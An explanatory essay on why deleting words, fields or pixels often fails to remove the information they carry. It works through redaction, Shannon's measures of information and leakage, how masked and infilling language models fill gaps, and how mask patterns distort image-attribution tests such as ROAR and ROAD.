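# Why deleting information from a model's input often fails to remove it

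## Deleting a piece of data and removing what it says

To delete information from a record is to take away the words, the column or the number that states it. The information itself may stay behind, because a reader can sometimes work it out from the rest of the record. A short medical note shows how. Before passing it on, a clerk has blacked out the diagnosis:

> Male, 54. Diagnosis: ████████. Continue insulin. Review in three months.

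Blacking out the word "diabetes" in a patient's record doesn't remove the diagnosis if the record still mentions insulin. Nearly everyone who takes insulin takes it for diabetes, so most readers can work out the missing word.

Something similar happens when a bank drops ethnicity from a credit model but keeps the postcode, when a statistics office publishes records without names, and when researchers switch off part of a neural network to see how it performs without that part. The following terms apply to all these cases. Deletion means taking away or overwriting one carrier of a piece of information, such as a word, a column or a network component's output. Removal means making the information unrecoverable, beyond some stated limit, from everything that remains. The secret, written S, is the fact the deletion is meant to hide. In the note, S is whether this man has diabetes, not the word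 "diabetes". The remainder, R, is everything the reader still sees, including the black bar. Background knowledge is whatever the reader knows from elsewhere.

Redaction means deleting chosen spans of a document. *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text*, by Gusain and Leith, describes it as replacing selected words with an uninformative mask symbol, and notes that the surrounding words may still let a reader estimate the hidden one. (Some masks also give information, since the length of a black bar hints at the length of the word.) Ordinary language makes such estimates easy because it is redundant. Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* gives the example that in English a u always follows a q, so a writer can leave out the u without losing information. His *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) had estimated the redundancy of English at roughly 50%,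 counting only patterns up to about eight letters long. Shannon arrived at that figure partly by deleting letters from a passage and seeing whether someone could restore them.

### Measuring what remains

Shannon quantified uncertainty as entropy, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a question whose answer the reader already knows for certain has an entropy of zero. A yes-or-no question with one answer more likely than the other falls in between. If 10% of a clinic's patients have diabetes, the entropy of whether the next patient has it is only 0.47 bits, because the answer is probably "no".

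Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the secret that a reader still has, on average, after seeing the remainder. Mutual information is the drop from the first figure to the second: how much seeing R reduces uncertainty about S. With $s$ running over the possible answers and $r$ over the possible remainders, the definitions are:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 p(s)$$

$$H(S\mid R) = \sum_r p(r)\,H(S\mid R=r)$$

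$$I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S\mid R)$$

Shannon proved that learning one thing never raises the average uncertainty about another, and leaves it unchanged only if the two are independent. So $I(S;R)$ is never negative, and it is zero only when nothing the reader sees changes the odds on the secret. Deletion removes the secret in the strict sense only when it meets this condition. In his work on secrecy systems, Shannon called the condition perfect secrecy, meaning that an enemy who intercepts the coded message gives every possible original the probability it had before.

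Nobody reads a remainder in isolation, though, so background knowledge has to go into the sum. Some of it is general, like the fact that insulin treats diabetes, and this part is already there, in the probabilities that connect R with S. Some of it concerns the particular case. A neighbour may have seen the man in the waiting room of the diabetes clinic. If K stands for particular facts of that kind, strict removal requires $I(S;R,K)=0$, and the total splits into two parts:

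$$I(S;R,K) = I(S;K) + I(S;R\mid K)$$

The term $I(S;K)$ is what the reader already knew, and editing the note can't change it. The clerk is responsible only for $I(S;R\mid K)$, which is what the note adds. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) allows for side information in much the same way in its measure of leakage. How much the reader knows is a judgement call, and people err by assuming too little. Shannon assumed that the enemy knew everything about the cipher except the key, and defended this assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe".

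### The insulin note in numbers

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have diabetes. Of those 100, 60% take insulin, compared with 1% of the other 900. Insulin therefore appears in the notes of 60 patients with diabetes and 9 without.

| | Insulin in the note | No insulin in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Notes per 1,000 | 69 | 931 |
| Patients with diabetes among them | 60 | 40 |
| Probability of diabetes after reading | 87% | 4.3% |
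| Uncertainty after reading | 0.56 bits | 0.26 bits |

Seeing the word "insulin" raises the probability of diabetes from 10% to about 87%, but the average effect over all 1,000 notes is much smaller. The 931 notes without the word change the probability only a little, and they far outnumber the 69 that contain it. Averaged over all the notes, uncertainty about the diagnosis falls from 0.47 bits to 0.28, so the mutual information is about 0.19 bits. A hospital that allows its notes to leak at most 0.2 bits on average could therefore release this note, along with those of the other 59 patients with diabetes whose notes mention insulin.

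Looking at the worst note instead of the average one can fix this, but the measure must be chosen carefully. *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (du Pin Calmon and Fawaz, 2012) defines, alongside the average, a "maximum information leakage", the largest fall in entropy that any single output can cause. On the insulin figures that maximum is only 0.21 bits, and it comes from the notes that do not mention insulin. As the table shows, a reader who sees "insulin" goes from 90% sure of "no" to 87% sure of "yes", so entropy rises slightly, from 0.47 to 0.56 bits. Entropy measures only how unsure the reader is, so it does not capture the change from "no" to "yes".

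Comparing the probabilities directly works better here. In *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022) find, for each possible output, the answer whose probability that output multiplies the most, and take the logarithm of that factor. A note with insulin has a factor of 8.7, which gives 3.1 bits, while a note without it gives 0.09 bits. They argue that an average guarantee may be too weak where privacy requirements are strict, such as in healthcare.

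The gap between average and worst case also appears in larger examples. Issa and colleagues retell one by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, given here with a 64-bit secret key. One system outputs the whole key when its last three bits are zero, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise outputs the same dummy value. Another system always outputs only the first nine bits. By mutual information the first system leaks less, about 8.2 bits against 9. Yet an attacker who watches the first has at least a one-in-eight chance of naming the full key, while an attacker who watches the second has one chance in 2<sup>55</sup>. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that the measure comes from the design of communication lines, where an average over many uses is the right quantity, but that this average is unsuitable when an attacker sees a single output.

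Issa and colleagues therefore measure how many times more likely a correct guess becomes, for whatever aspect of the secret the attacker cares about. They still average over outputs, which they say suits a designer who can accept a very unlikely disaster. In the example, however, the disaster happens to 60 of the 100 patients who have something to hide.

Adding noise on top of deletion does not by itself solve the problem. In Evfimievski's *Randomization in Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, shoppers send a server their ten-item baskets, but first replace each item, with a probability of 80%, with a random one out of 10,000. If 1% of ten million baskets originally contain the same three items, about 814 baskets contain all three after the scrambling. In about 800 of those, all three were there from the start, because random replacement rarely brings three specific items together. When the server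 finds all three in a scrambled basket, it can therefore be 98% certain that the shopper bought them, up from 1%. Only about 800 of the 100,000 shoppers who bought all three are exposed in this way, so an average would barely reflect the exposure.

### Two fields that are harmless apart

A common way to check a file before release is to go through it field by field and drop whatever correlates with the secret. This can miss a secret that the fields reveal only in combination. Suppose a file contains two fields, A and B, which record independent fair coin tosses as 0 or 1. The secret S is 1 when the fields differ and 0 when they agree, a relation called exclusive or and written $S = A \oplus B$. Neither field correlates with S on its own, so the check keeps both, and anyone who has both can work out S.

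| A | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. Someone who knows only that A is 1 is left with the last two rows, in which S is 1 once and 0 once, so the odds have not moved. The same goes for B. Someone who knows both fields knows the secret outright:

$$I(S;A)=0,\qquad I(S;B)=0,\qquad I(S;A,B)=1 \text{ bit}$$

This is also the smallest perfect cipher. Shannon gives it as the extreme case, in which the only possible messages are "yes" and "no". One field is the key and the other is the coded message, and neither reveals the secret on its own. In this case, deleting either field completely removes the secret from the file.

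Deleting A removes the secret S only from the file. If somebody has already published A elsewhere, readers can combine it with B to recover the full bit. An auditor who tests B against S alone will correctly measure a mutual information of zero and approve the release, but should have tested $I(S;B\mid A)$, which is 1. Exact relations like this are rare outside cryptography, but weaker ones, in which several ordinary details together reveal something none of them reveals alone, are common in data about people.

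### The ceiling, and how close a reader gets to it

Mutual information also sets a limit on what any reader can achieve. Suppose a model computes an output O from the remainder and its background knowledge, with or without some random choices along the way, and has no other access to the secret. Then

$$I(S;O) \le I(S;R,K)$$

The data-processing inequality limits what any model can extract about the secret to what the redacted note R and the other information available to the model, K, together contain. This is because computation can rearrange or discard information but cannot add any. If R and K contain nothing about the secret, even a better model cannot recover it. However, the inequality does not limit what K includes. K is very large for a model that can search the web, and it contains the secret itself if the model's training data included the unredacted note.

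An upper limit on information, measured in bits, only loosely determines how often a reader will be right. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) uses known bounds to give a range for the best possible accuracy when two answers are equally common. With half a bit of information, for instance, that accuracy is somewhere between 75% and 89%. When one answer is more common than the other, accuracy can be badly misleading. Guessing "no diabetes" for every patient is right 90% of the time without using any information about the individual patient, while a reader who makes full use of the word "insulin" is right only 95% of the time.

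Real readers often fall well short of the ceiling. If the note had read "continue Lantus", a pharmacist would recognise a brand of insulin, and many other people would see a meaningless word. The mutual information would hardly change, because it assumes a reader who misses nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version that depends on who is reading. They describe a reader by the set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that this reader is able to use. Each rule turns what the reader sees into probabilities for the secret, and pays a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to the true answer shrinks. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(S\mid R)$ is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the set can reach with the remainder in view, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(S\mid\varnothing)$ is the lowest without it. Usable information is the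 improvement:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to S) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(S\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(S\mid R)$$

When the set contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. It is zero for every reader when S and R are independent, which is why strict removal is so attractive. Between these extremes, it depends on the reader. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them, but a reader without the key gets almost nothing. Decrypting the messages makes much more of the information usable without increasing the total, so it doesn't violate the data-processing inequality. The same gap occurs inside neural networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that an internal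 representation can encode a variable in such a tangled form that the total information is high but the usable information is low.

Xu and colleagues prove that a reader with more rules at hand never does worse, with the remainder or without it. Both terms of the difference can therefore fall, so usable information need not grow with the reader's ability. But if every reader in the comparison already knows the base rate (here, that 10% of patients have diabetes), the first term is the same for all of them, and usable information never shrinks as ability grows. For a yes-or-no secret, that is a mild assumption. A released document stays as it is while its readers improve, so a deletion that works when the document is released can fail against readers a decade later.

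*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases, which, unlike the average, can be negative. This happens when a reader would have done better to ignore the input, as with the nine patients who take insulin but don't have diabetes. Going by the drug lowers the probability a reader gives to the truth about them from 90% to 13%, a loss of about 2.8 bits. The clerk's redaction doesn't protect these patients either, because readers can still wrongly conclude that they have diabetes.

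### The argument that deletion does not remove

Reports of failed deletion come from very different fields, and most of them rest on one argument:

1. The remainder, or the reader's background knowledge, carries information about the secret.
2. The model, or whoever else is reading, can extract that information.
3. So deleting the carrier has not removed the secret.

The logic is fine. Whether the premises hold is a question about each particular case, and sometimes they do not.

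The remaining data may contain no information about what was deleted. If the note had listed paracetamol, and patients with diabetes took it exactly as often as everyone else, the probability of diabetes would stay at 10%. A file with only one of the two exclusive-or fields is also safe, as long as the other field is unavailable. Differential privacy applies the same idea by adding noise so that no single person's data can change a published result by much. Context can also narrow down a secret without fully revealing it. Gusain and Leith masked the last word of "he was stationed at singapore" and had BART, a language model trained to repair damaged text, complete the sentence. Its five best completions ended in "the", a colon, "Gettysburg", "Ft." and "Knox". A reader can tell from the remaining words that the man had a posting, but very little about where.

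Information may also be present but beyond the reader's powers, as when a text is encrypted with a secure cipher and the reader has no key. Whether information is recoverable in this sense depends on the reader, so it is easy to conclude too much from a test. Gusain and Leith masked growing shares of the informative words in news stories, reviews and medical texts, and trained a simple classifier to guess each text's category, such as whether it was about cancer. The guesses stayed accurate when under about 20% of the words were masked, but were no better than chance above about 80%. This is good evidence that the heavily masked texts held almost nothing usable by a classifier that works from word frequencies. It is much weaker evidence that they held nothing at all, since a stronger reader might have found a pattern that this classifier could not represent.

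A correct guess needs to be interpreted as cautiously as a failed one. The model may have guessed from the base rate and been right by chance. If the original document was in its training data, the model may instead be reproducing the secret from there. In that case, the leak comes from the model's background knowledge, and no further edit to the note would have prevented it.

Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion depends on the limit chosen, because removing information means making it unrecoverable beyond a stated limit. Deletion succeeds for the insulin note if the limit is an average of at most 0.2 bits, but fails if the rule is that no note may raise anyone's probability of diabetes above 50%. Much of the disagreement over whether a deletion "worked" comes from people not saying which kind of limit they mean.

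All of this assumes that the clerk really deleted the word, but sometimes text is only covered up. A PDF can hold a black rectangle drawn over text that is still in the file, and anyone can select and copy that text. The remainder then contains the secret verbatim, $I(S;R)$ equals $H(S)$, and the reader needs no model or knowledge of medicine to recover it. This is a mistake in using the software, and an export that discards the covered text fixes it. The same export would not change the insulin note, because the word has already been deleted from it.

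## How a predictive model fills in a gap

A reader can recover a truly deleted word only by guessing. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon measured how well people guess English text. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, choosing among the 26 letters and the space, and Shannon gave the correct character after each wrong guess. The subject guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly on the first attempt. Most of the mistakes came at the start of a word or syllable, where the sentence could still continue in several ways.

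Shannon then wrote the passage out again with a dash for every letter that the subject had guessed:

```
READING LAMP ON THE DESK
REA----------O------D---
```

Most of the line has gone, but somebody who guesses exactly as the subject did could restore all of it, because each dash means "your first guess is right". In that setting, deleting 69% of the letters removes nothing. (A black bar is less helpful than a dash, since it doesn't confirm the guess.)

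To get a figure in bits, Shannon had the subject keep guessing until the right letter came up, and counted the guesses. With no earlier text to go on, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time. With 100 letters in view, the subject's first guess was right 80% of the time. If $q_i$ is the share of letters found at the $i$-th guess, the entropy $F$ of the next letter lies between two limits:

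$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i\log_2 q_i$$

When the preceding 100 letters were known, Shannon's lower and upper limits on the entropy of English were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. If all 27 symbols were equally likely and independent, the entropy would be 4.75 bits. Redundancy is the proportion by which the patterns of the language reduce that maximum. Shannon now put it at roughly 75%, up from the 50% he had found from short patterns alone. An ideal code could therefore shrink English to about a quarter of its length, but this doesn't mean that someone could delete any three letters in four and recover them. The numbers are also rough, since Shannon used only one subject, as Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii point out in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*.

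Text after a gap helps almost as much as text before it. When the subject guessed each letter from the ones after it, 66 of 101 first guesses were right, compared with 70 when the subject guessed from the ones before it.

Language models can be used in the same game, and have the advantage of giving a probability for every possible continuation. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four fairly small models this way. With 100 characters of context, the results fell within Shannon's limits, but on ordinary web text the uncertainty kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. A clue several pages from the gap can therefore still help a model fill it.

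### Training on deleted words

Models are good at filling in gaps because developers train them to do it. The clearest case is BERT, a Google language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained on books and Wikipedia. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They didn't mask every chosen token because the mask token never appears in the ordinary text the model handles later. For each chosen position, the network uses the text on both sides to compute a probability for each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the network's weights to give the original token a higher probability.

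The loss is the number that training tries to make small. Here $M$ is the set of chosen positions, $x_i$ the original token at position $i$, $\tilde{x}$ the damaged passage and $\theta$ the weights:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\log_2 p_\theta(x_i\mid \tilde{x})$$

A model that gave the original token a probability of one half pays one bit, and a model that gave it one sixteenth pays four. Over a very large amount of text, the average payment splits into parts. Write $X$ for the deleted token and $C$ for everything around it:

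$$\text{average loss} = H(X\mid C) + D = H(X) - I(X;C) + D$$

$D$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. Training can't change the entropy of English or the mutual information between a word and its surroundings, so it can only lower the loss by shrinking $D$. If the model ignores some clue $c$, its average loss stays above the minimum by at least $I(X;c\mid \text{rest of } C)$, the information that the clue adds to the rest of the passage. Training therefore rewards the model for using every correlation between a gap and its surroundings, in proportion to how much it helps, whether the clue is a grammatical ending or a drug that gives away a diagnosis.

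In practice, no model gets $D$ down to zero, because learning a rare clue reduces $D$ only slightly and takes a lot of text. In the model that Scheibner and colleagues trained themselves, prediction from nearby text soon levelled off, while prediction from distant text improved much more slowly.

Real deletions often cover a full name or a sentence rather than one token. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model, describes a training task closer to this. A single mask token replaces each run of deleted tokens, and the model has to write out the whole run. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, call this kind of task infilling and note that the model usually isn't told how many tokens are missing.

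Most chat models learn from next-word prediction instead. The loss is the same, except that the context is only the text before the gap, and every word in the training data takes its turn as the gap. Such a model can still use what comes afterwards. If $a$ is the text before the gap, $b$ the text after it and $m$ a candidate for the middle, then

$$p(m\mid a,b) \;\propto\; p(m\mid a)\;p(b\mid a,m)$$

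and a left-to-right model can compute both factors. It tries a candidate and works out how likely that makes the rest of the document. This is easy for a shortlist of names. Without a shortlist, as *Meet in the Middle* (2023) explains, the search takes time exponential in the length of the gap. Five missing tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 give about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> combinations.

In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) avoided the search by rearranging the training data. They cut a span from the middle of a document and moved it to the end, so that the model sees the text on both sides of the gap before it predicts the span. Training on a large share of such documents did not harm ordinary left-to-right writing. This rearrangement is often unnecessary with a modern chat model, since a user can paste in the whole document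 and ask for the missing words.

He, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the method to images in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. They cut pictures into patches, hid 75% of the patches at random and trained a network to predict the missing pixels. They could hide five times the share that BERT does because pictures are repetitive. With only a few patches missing, the network could extend the neighbouring colours and lines without learning anything about objects. The loss was the squared difference between predicted and true pixels. When several pictures are possible, the prediction that minimises this loss is their average, which may match none of them. Some of the published reconstructions look reasonable but differ from the original photograph.

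### One gap, clue by clue

Suppose a clerk has deleted one word from a letter:

> Anna moved to ██████ in May to work at the shipyard.

Two pages later, the letter mentions her flat overlooking the Clyde, which is the river that runs through Glasgow. That is a second mention of the city, though it doesn't use the name. Bayes' rule gives the effect of each clue $c$ on each candidate word $w$:

$$p(w\mid c)=\frac{p(w)\,p(c\mid w)}{\sum_{v}p(v)\,p(c\mid v)}$$

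The calculation multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely the clue would be if that candidate were the missing word, then rescales the results so that they total 100%. The table applies this to six candidates, using invented figures. Grammar rules out everything but place names. A shipyard is ten times as likely in Glasgow or Hamburg as in London, and a hundred times as likely as in Madrid. The remark about the Clyde is a hundred times as likely if Anna lives in Glasgow as if she lives in any of the other cities.

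| Candidate | Before any clue | After grammar | After "shipyard" | After "the Clyde" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| because | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| never | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| London | 20% | 50% | 17% | 0.4% |
| Madrid | 10% | 25% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| Hamburg | 5% | 12.5% | 41% | 1.0% |
| Glasgow | 5% | 12.5% | 41% | 98.6% |
| Loss if the word was "Glasgow" | 4.3 bits | 3.0 bits | 1.3 bits | 0.02 bits |

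A neural network produces the final probabilities directly, without filling in a table like this, but the loss pushes them towards the ones Bayes' rule would give. The table's bottom row shows how much each clue helps a model in training.

If a careful clerk also deleted the reference to the shipyard, the model would still give Glasgow a probability of 93%, based on the grammar and the Clyde alone.

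### When the answer fits but is wrong

The table leaves out Greenock, a shipbuilding town further down the Clyde, which fits the letter about as well as Glasgow does. If Anna moved there, a model trained on text that never mentioned Greenock would wrongly fill the gap with "Glasgow", at close to 100% probability. The deletion would then have hidden the name of the town, but not that Anna now lives in Scotland, since Glasgow is in Scotland too. Whether it succeeded depends on which of these the clerk wanted to hide.

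A model may recover the exact word, narrow the possibilities to a few, or write something fluent but false. A test that counts only exact matches misses the narrowing. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person in Qatar for whom a model guesses Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain, in that order. The model fails if only its top guess is scored and succeeds if its top three are, but in both cases someone looking for this person learns to look in the Gulf.

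A completion can read well and still be wrong, so fluency doesn't show that a model has recovered the deleted words. If two letters are identical except that one says "Glasgow" and the other says "Greenock", deleting that word makes them the same. A model that always gives its most probable answer will then fill both gaps with the same word, which will read equally well in both letters but can be right in only one. How well a completion fits depends only on the completion and the remaining text, not on what was deleted. To find out whether a model recovers deleted words, we have to compare its answers with the originals over many gaps and check that it does better than it would without the surrounding text.

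Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *What am I missing here?*, measured both how well a replacement sentence fits and how closely it matches the original. They deleted a sentence from each of 400 short stories, 400 recipes and 400 Wikipedia articles, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to supply it. On Wikipedia the replacements scored only 0.31 to 0.34 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where a close match scores near 1. Yet a reader who didn't know which sentence was which had no preference in 35 to 38 cases out of 50. On recipes the replacements were closer to the original, at 0.49 to 0.53, but for two of the three models the reader preferred the original more often than on Wikipedia. A wrong step in a recipe is easy to spot. The only reader was an author of the paper, and the models date from 2024, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight. But they do show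 that replacements can be closer to the original and still fit less well.

People sometimes want a false completion. In *Recovering from Privacy-Preserving Masking with Large Language Models*, Vats, Liu and colleagues (2023) masked words likely to be private and had models fill the gaps with substitutes of the same type, without trying to restore the originals. They then trained another language model on the result and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between (lower is better). On one dataset, where the masks covered names and similar details, perplexity was 37.3 with the original text, 38.5 with the substitutes and 41.7 with the masks left in, so the substitutes were almost as useful for training as the original text.

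A model that fills a gap with the exact original text may be recalling it from training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests for this by hiding one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asking a model for the original wording. The rest of the question doesn't determine that wording, so if the model reproduces it, the question was probably in its training data.

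### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models tend to get closer to the original, but their completions don't necessarily read better. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, gave 20 open models 9,142 passages with one to three sentences missing. Another model rated each completion out of five for qualities such as fluency and fit, and automatic measures compared it with the original. With a short instruction, Google's Gemma 2 models gave these results:

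| Parameters | Similarity to the original (0 to 1) | Rated quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.342 | 4.02 |
| 9 billion | 0.358 | 3.83 |
| 27 billion | 0.365 | 3.79 |

The smallest of the three Gemma models was the least accurate, but it had the highest rating of all 20 models for how well its text reads. Judging recovery by that rating would therefore have favored the wrong Gemma model. The differences are small, though, and a second judge reversed the order of one pair of models that the team rechecked.

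Makhlouf and colleagues found that, within a model family, larger models are generally better at guessing personal attributes, such as where somebody lives or how old they are. Size is a poor predictor of accuracy across families. In their test on 525 synthetic conversations, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

Reasoning before answering can help a model fill in missing text more than a larger size does. In *Can MLLMs "Read" What is Missing?*, Guo, Huang and Fang (2026) covered up text in images of documents, web pages and diagrams, and scored models' answers out of 100 for accuracy. The 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored 33.8 with reasoning switched on and 23.3 with it off, while the 122-billion-parameter version scored 29.2 and 18.0. Reasoning added 10 or 11 points, and more than tripling the size added about 5. The best model, Gemini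 3.1 Pro, scored 41.9. Many of the wrong answers were sensible. On a drawing of a grain store, for example, Gemini answered "VENT" for an opening in the roof whose covered label was "HATCH".

In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, asking models to think step by step raised the quality rating by only 0.6%. This is probably partly because their models were mostly older and smaller, but the gaps also differed. Guo and colleagues chose gaps by hand, keeping only those where the rest of the page contained enough evidence for a single answer, so reasoning could help a model find it. A sentence cut from a news story often has dozens of possible replacements, and reasoning can't determine which one the journalist wrote.

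## What the mark left by a deletion gives away

The mark left by a deletion can itself reveal what was deleted. Suppose a clinic sends patient records to an insurer and blacks out only the positive HIV test results, because negative ones seem harmless. The insurer then knows every result, since a black bar always means "positive". To prevent this, the clinic has to black out the negative results too.

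Most masks reveal less than that. Here is a line from an invented complaint file:

> Dr [PERSON 1] treated [PERSON 2] at [CLINIC]. [PERSON 2] later wrote to ████.

The position of the first mask, after "Dr", shows that this person is a doctor. The label on the third shows that the treatment took place in a clinic and not, say, a prison. The bar at the end has room for only about four characters. The numbers show that the patient wrote the letter. Without them, a reader couldn't tell which of the two wrote it, but the file would be much less useful to anyone investigating the complaint.

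### Separating the mask from the rest

Rong and colleagues worked out, for images, how much of what a reader learns comes from the mask. The secret C is the category of the picture. The mask M is a grid with a 1 for every deleted pixel and a 0 for every pixel that stays. The remainder, x′, is the picture with filler in place of the deleted pixels.

Someone who has both x′ and M can study the picture first and then the pattern, or the pattern first and then the picture. The total information about C is the same in either order:

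$$I(C;x',M) = I(C;x') + I(C;M\mid x')$$

$$I(C;x',M) = I(C;M) + I(C;x'\mid M)$$

The two right-hand sides are therefore equal, and rearranging them gives the identity:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is everything the remainder reveals about the category. The feature information, $I(C;x'\mid M)$, is what the picture adds once the locations of the holes are known. The mask information, $I(C;M)$, is what the pattern of holes reveals by itself. Rong and colleagues call $I(C;M\mid x')$ the mitigator. It is what the pattern would add once the filled-in picture is known, so it is large when the filler hides the holes well. If the holes are plain to see, the mitigator is zero and offsets none of the mask information.

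Their example is a classifier that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Suppose both sides are equally common, the background has nothing to do with the object, and somebody deletes exactly the pixels that show the object. The filler then decides whether the secret survives:

| | Solid grey filler | Filler that matches the background perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Feature information | 0 bits | 0 bits |
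| plus mask information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| minus mitigator | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| What the remainder reveals | 1 bit | 0 bits |

When an object is replaced with grey filler, the grey patch still marks where the object was, so a classifier can get every answer right without seeing the object.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) turns this idea into a test for any rule that chooses what to keep. Under its definition, a rule is free of label leakage if learning that the rule chose the kept values doesn't change the probability of any label for a reader who has already seen those values. The clinic's rule fails this test because a reader who knows when the clinic uses a black bar is certain of the HIV result, even if the rest of the record leaves it uncertain.

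Neural networks can also learn to exploit such leaks. Some explanation systems train two networks together, one to select a few features of each input and the other to predict the category from that selection. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that when the input fully determines the category and there are at least as many features as categories, the first network can select a single feature whose position encodes the category. The second network can then predict the category without using the feature's value, which misleads anyone who takes that feature as the reason for the prediction. *Hide&Seek* (2026) studies a related leak that can occur with any number of categories.

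### Testing explanations by deleting pixels

Mask information has distorted a common test of attribution methods, which score each pixel by how much it mattered to a classifier's answer. The test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the classifier's accuracy falls. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall quickly.

Deleting pixels can leave grey holes that don't appear in the ordinary photographs a classifier is trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with the average colour. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained a new classifier on pictures damaged in the same way, it reached 63.5%. The unfamiliar holes had therefore caused most of the drop, and the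 lost information only a small part.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It deletes the top-scoring pixels from both the training and the test pictures, trains a new classifier from scratch, and repeats the training five times to average out chance. They tried it on a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of each example's 16 numbers carried any information about the label. They ranked the numbers in exactly the wrong order and deleted them from the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the numbers were gone and only the informative ones were left to delete. On real photographs, the basic attribution methods did no better than random scores. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy estimates, clearly did better.

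But retraining introduces a different error, because the new classifier can learn to use the shapes of the deleted regions. If an attribution method picks out a bird precisely, deleting its top pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. The retrained classifier can use that shape to identify the bird, so its accuracy stays high and the method gets a lower score because it was precise. Rong and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They trained a classifier on the hole patterns alone, without any pixel values. For one attribution method, it was right almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full pictures.

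That casts doubt on rankings from ROAR. A method that scores well when the most important pixels are removed first should also score well when the least important are removed first, since accuracy should then stay high. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods both ways and found almost no correlation between the two rankings (−0.01). Of the four methods they plotted, one was worst when the most important pixels were removed first and best when the least important were removed first.

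They then filled the holes less visibly. Each deleted pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves for all of them together. It also adds a little random noise, so that a classifier can't detect the holes from pixels that exactly match this average. With this filler, the correlation between the two rankings rose to 0.61.

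Subtler filler also makes the pictures more like those the original classifier was trained on. Rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining now largely agreed, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". It tests an attribution method in 33 seconds, compared with over an hour for ROAR, but it depends on invented pixels. A network trained to find the filled-in pixels does much worse than with plain filler, but they can't always be hidden completely, because if the surviving pixels and the hole pattern both depend on the category, they must share some information.

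### When the mask misleads a classifier

A mask can also push a model towards a wrong answer, which researchers call missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the altered photographs to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. As they blacked out more patches, the model increasingly answered "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It labelled one partly blacked-out flatworm a crossword puzzle, which a grid of black squares resembles. Once a quarter of a picture was missing, most of the wrong answers were unrelated to what was still visible.

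This matters for tools such as LIME, which explains a classifier's answer by switching regions of the picture off and watching the answer change. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different filler colours. The regions it called important agreed across colours hardly more often than random choices would. (Similar trouble arises when researchers switch off components inside a network.)

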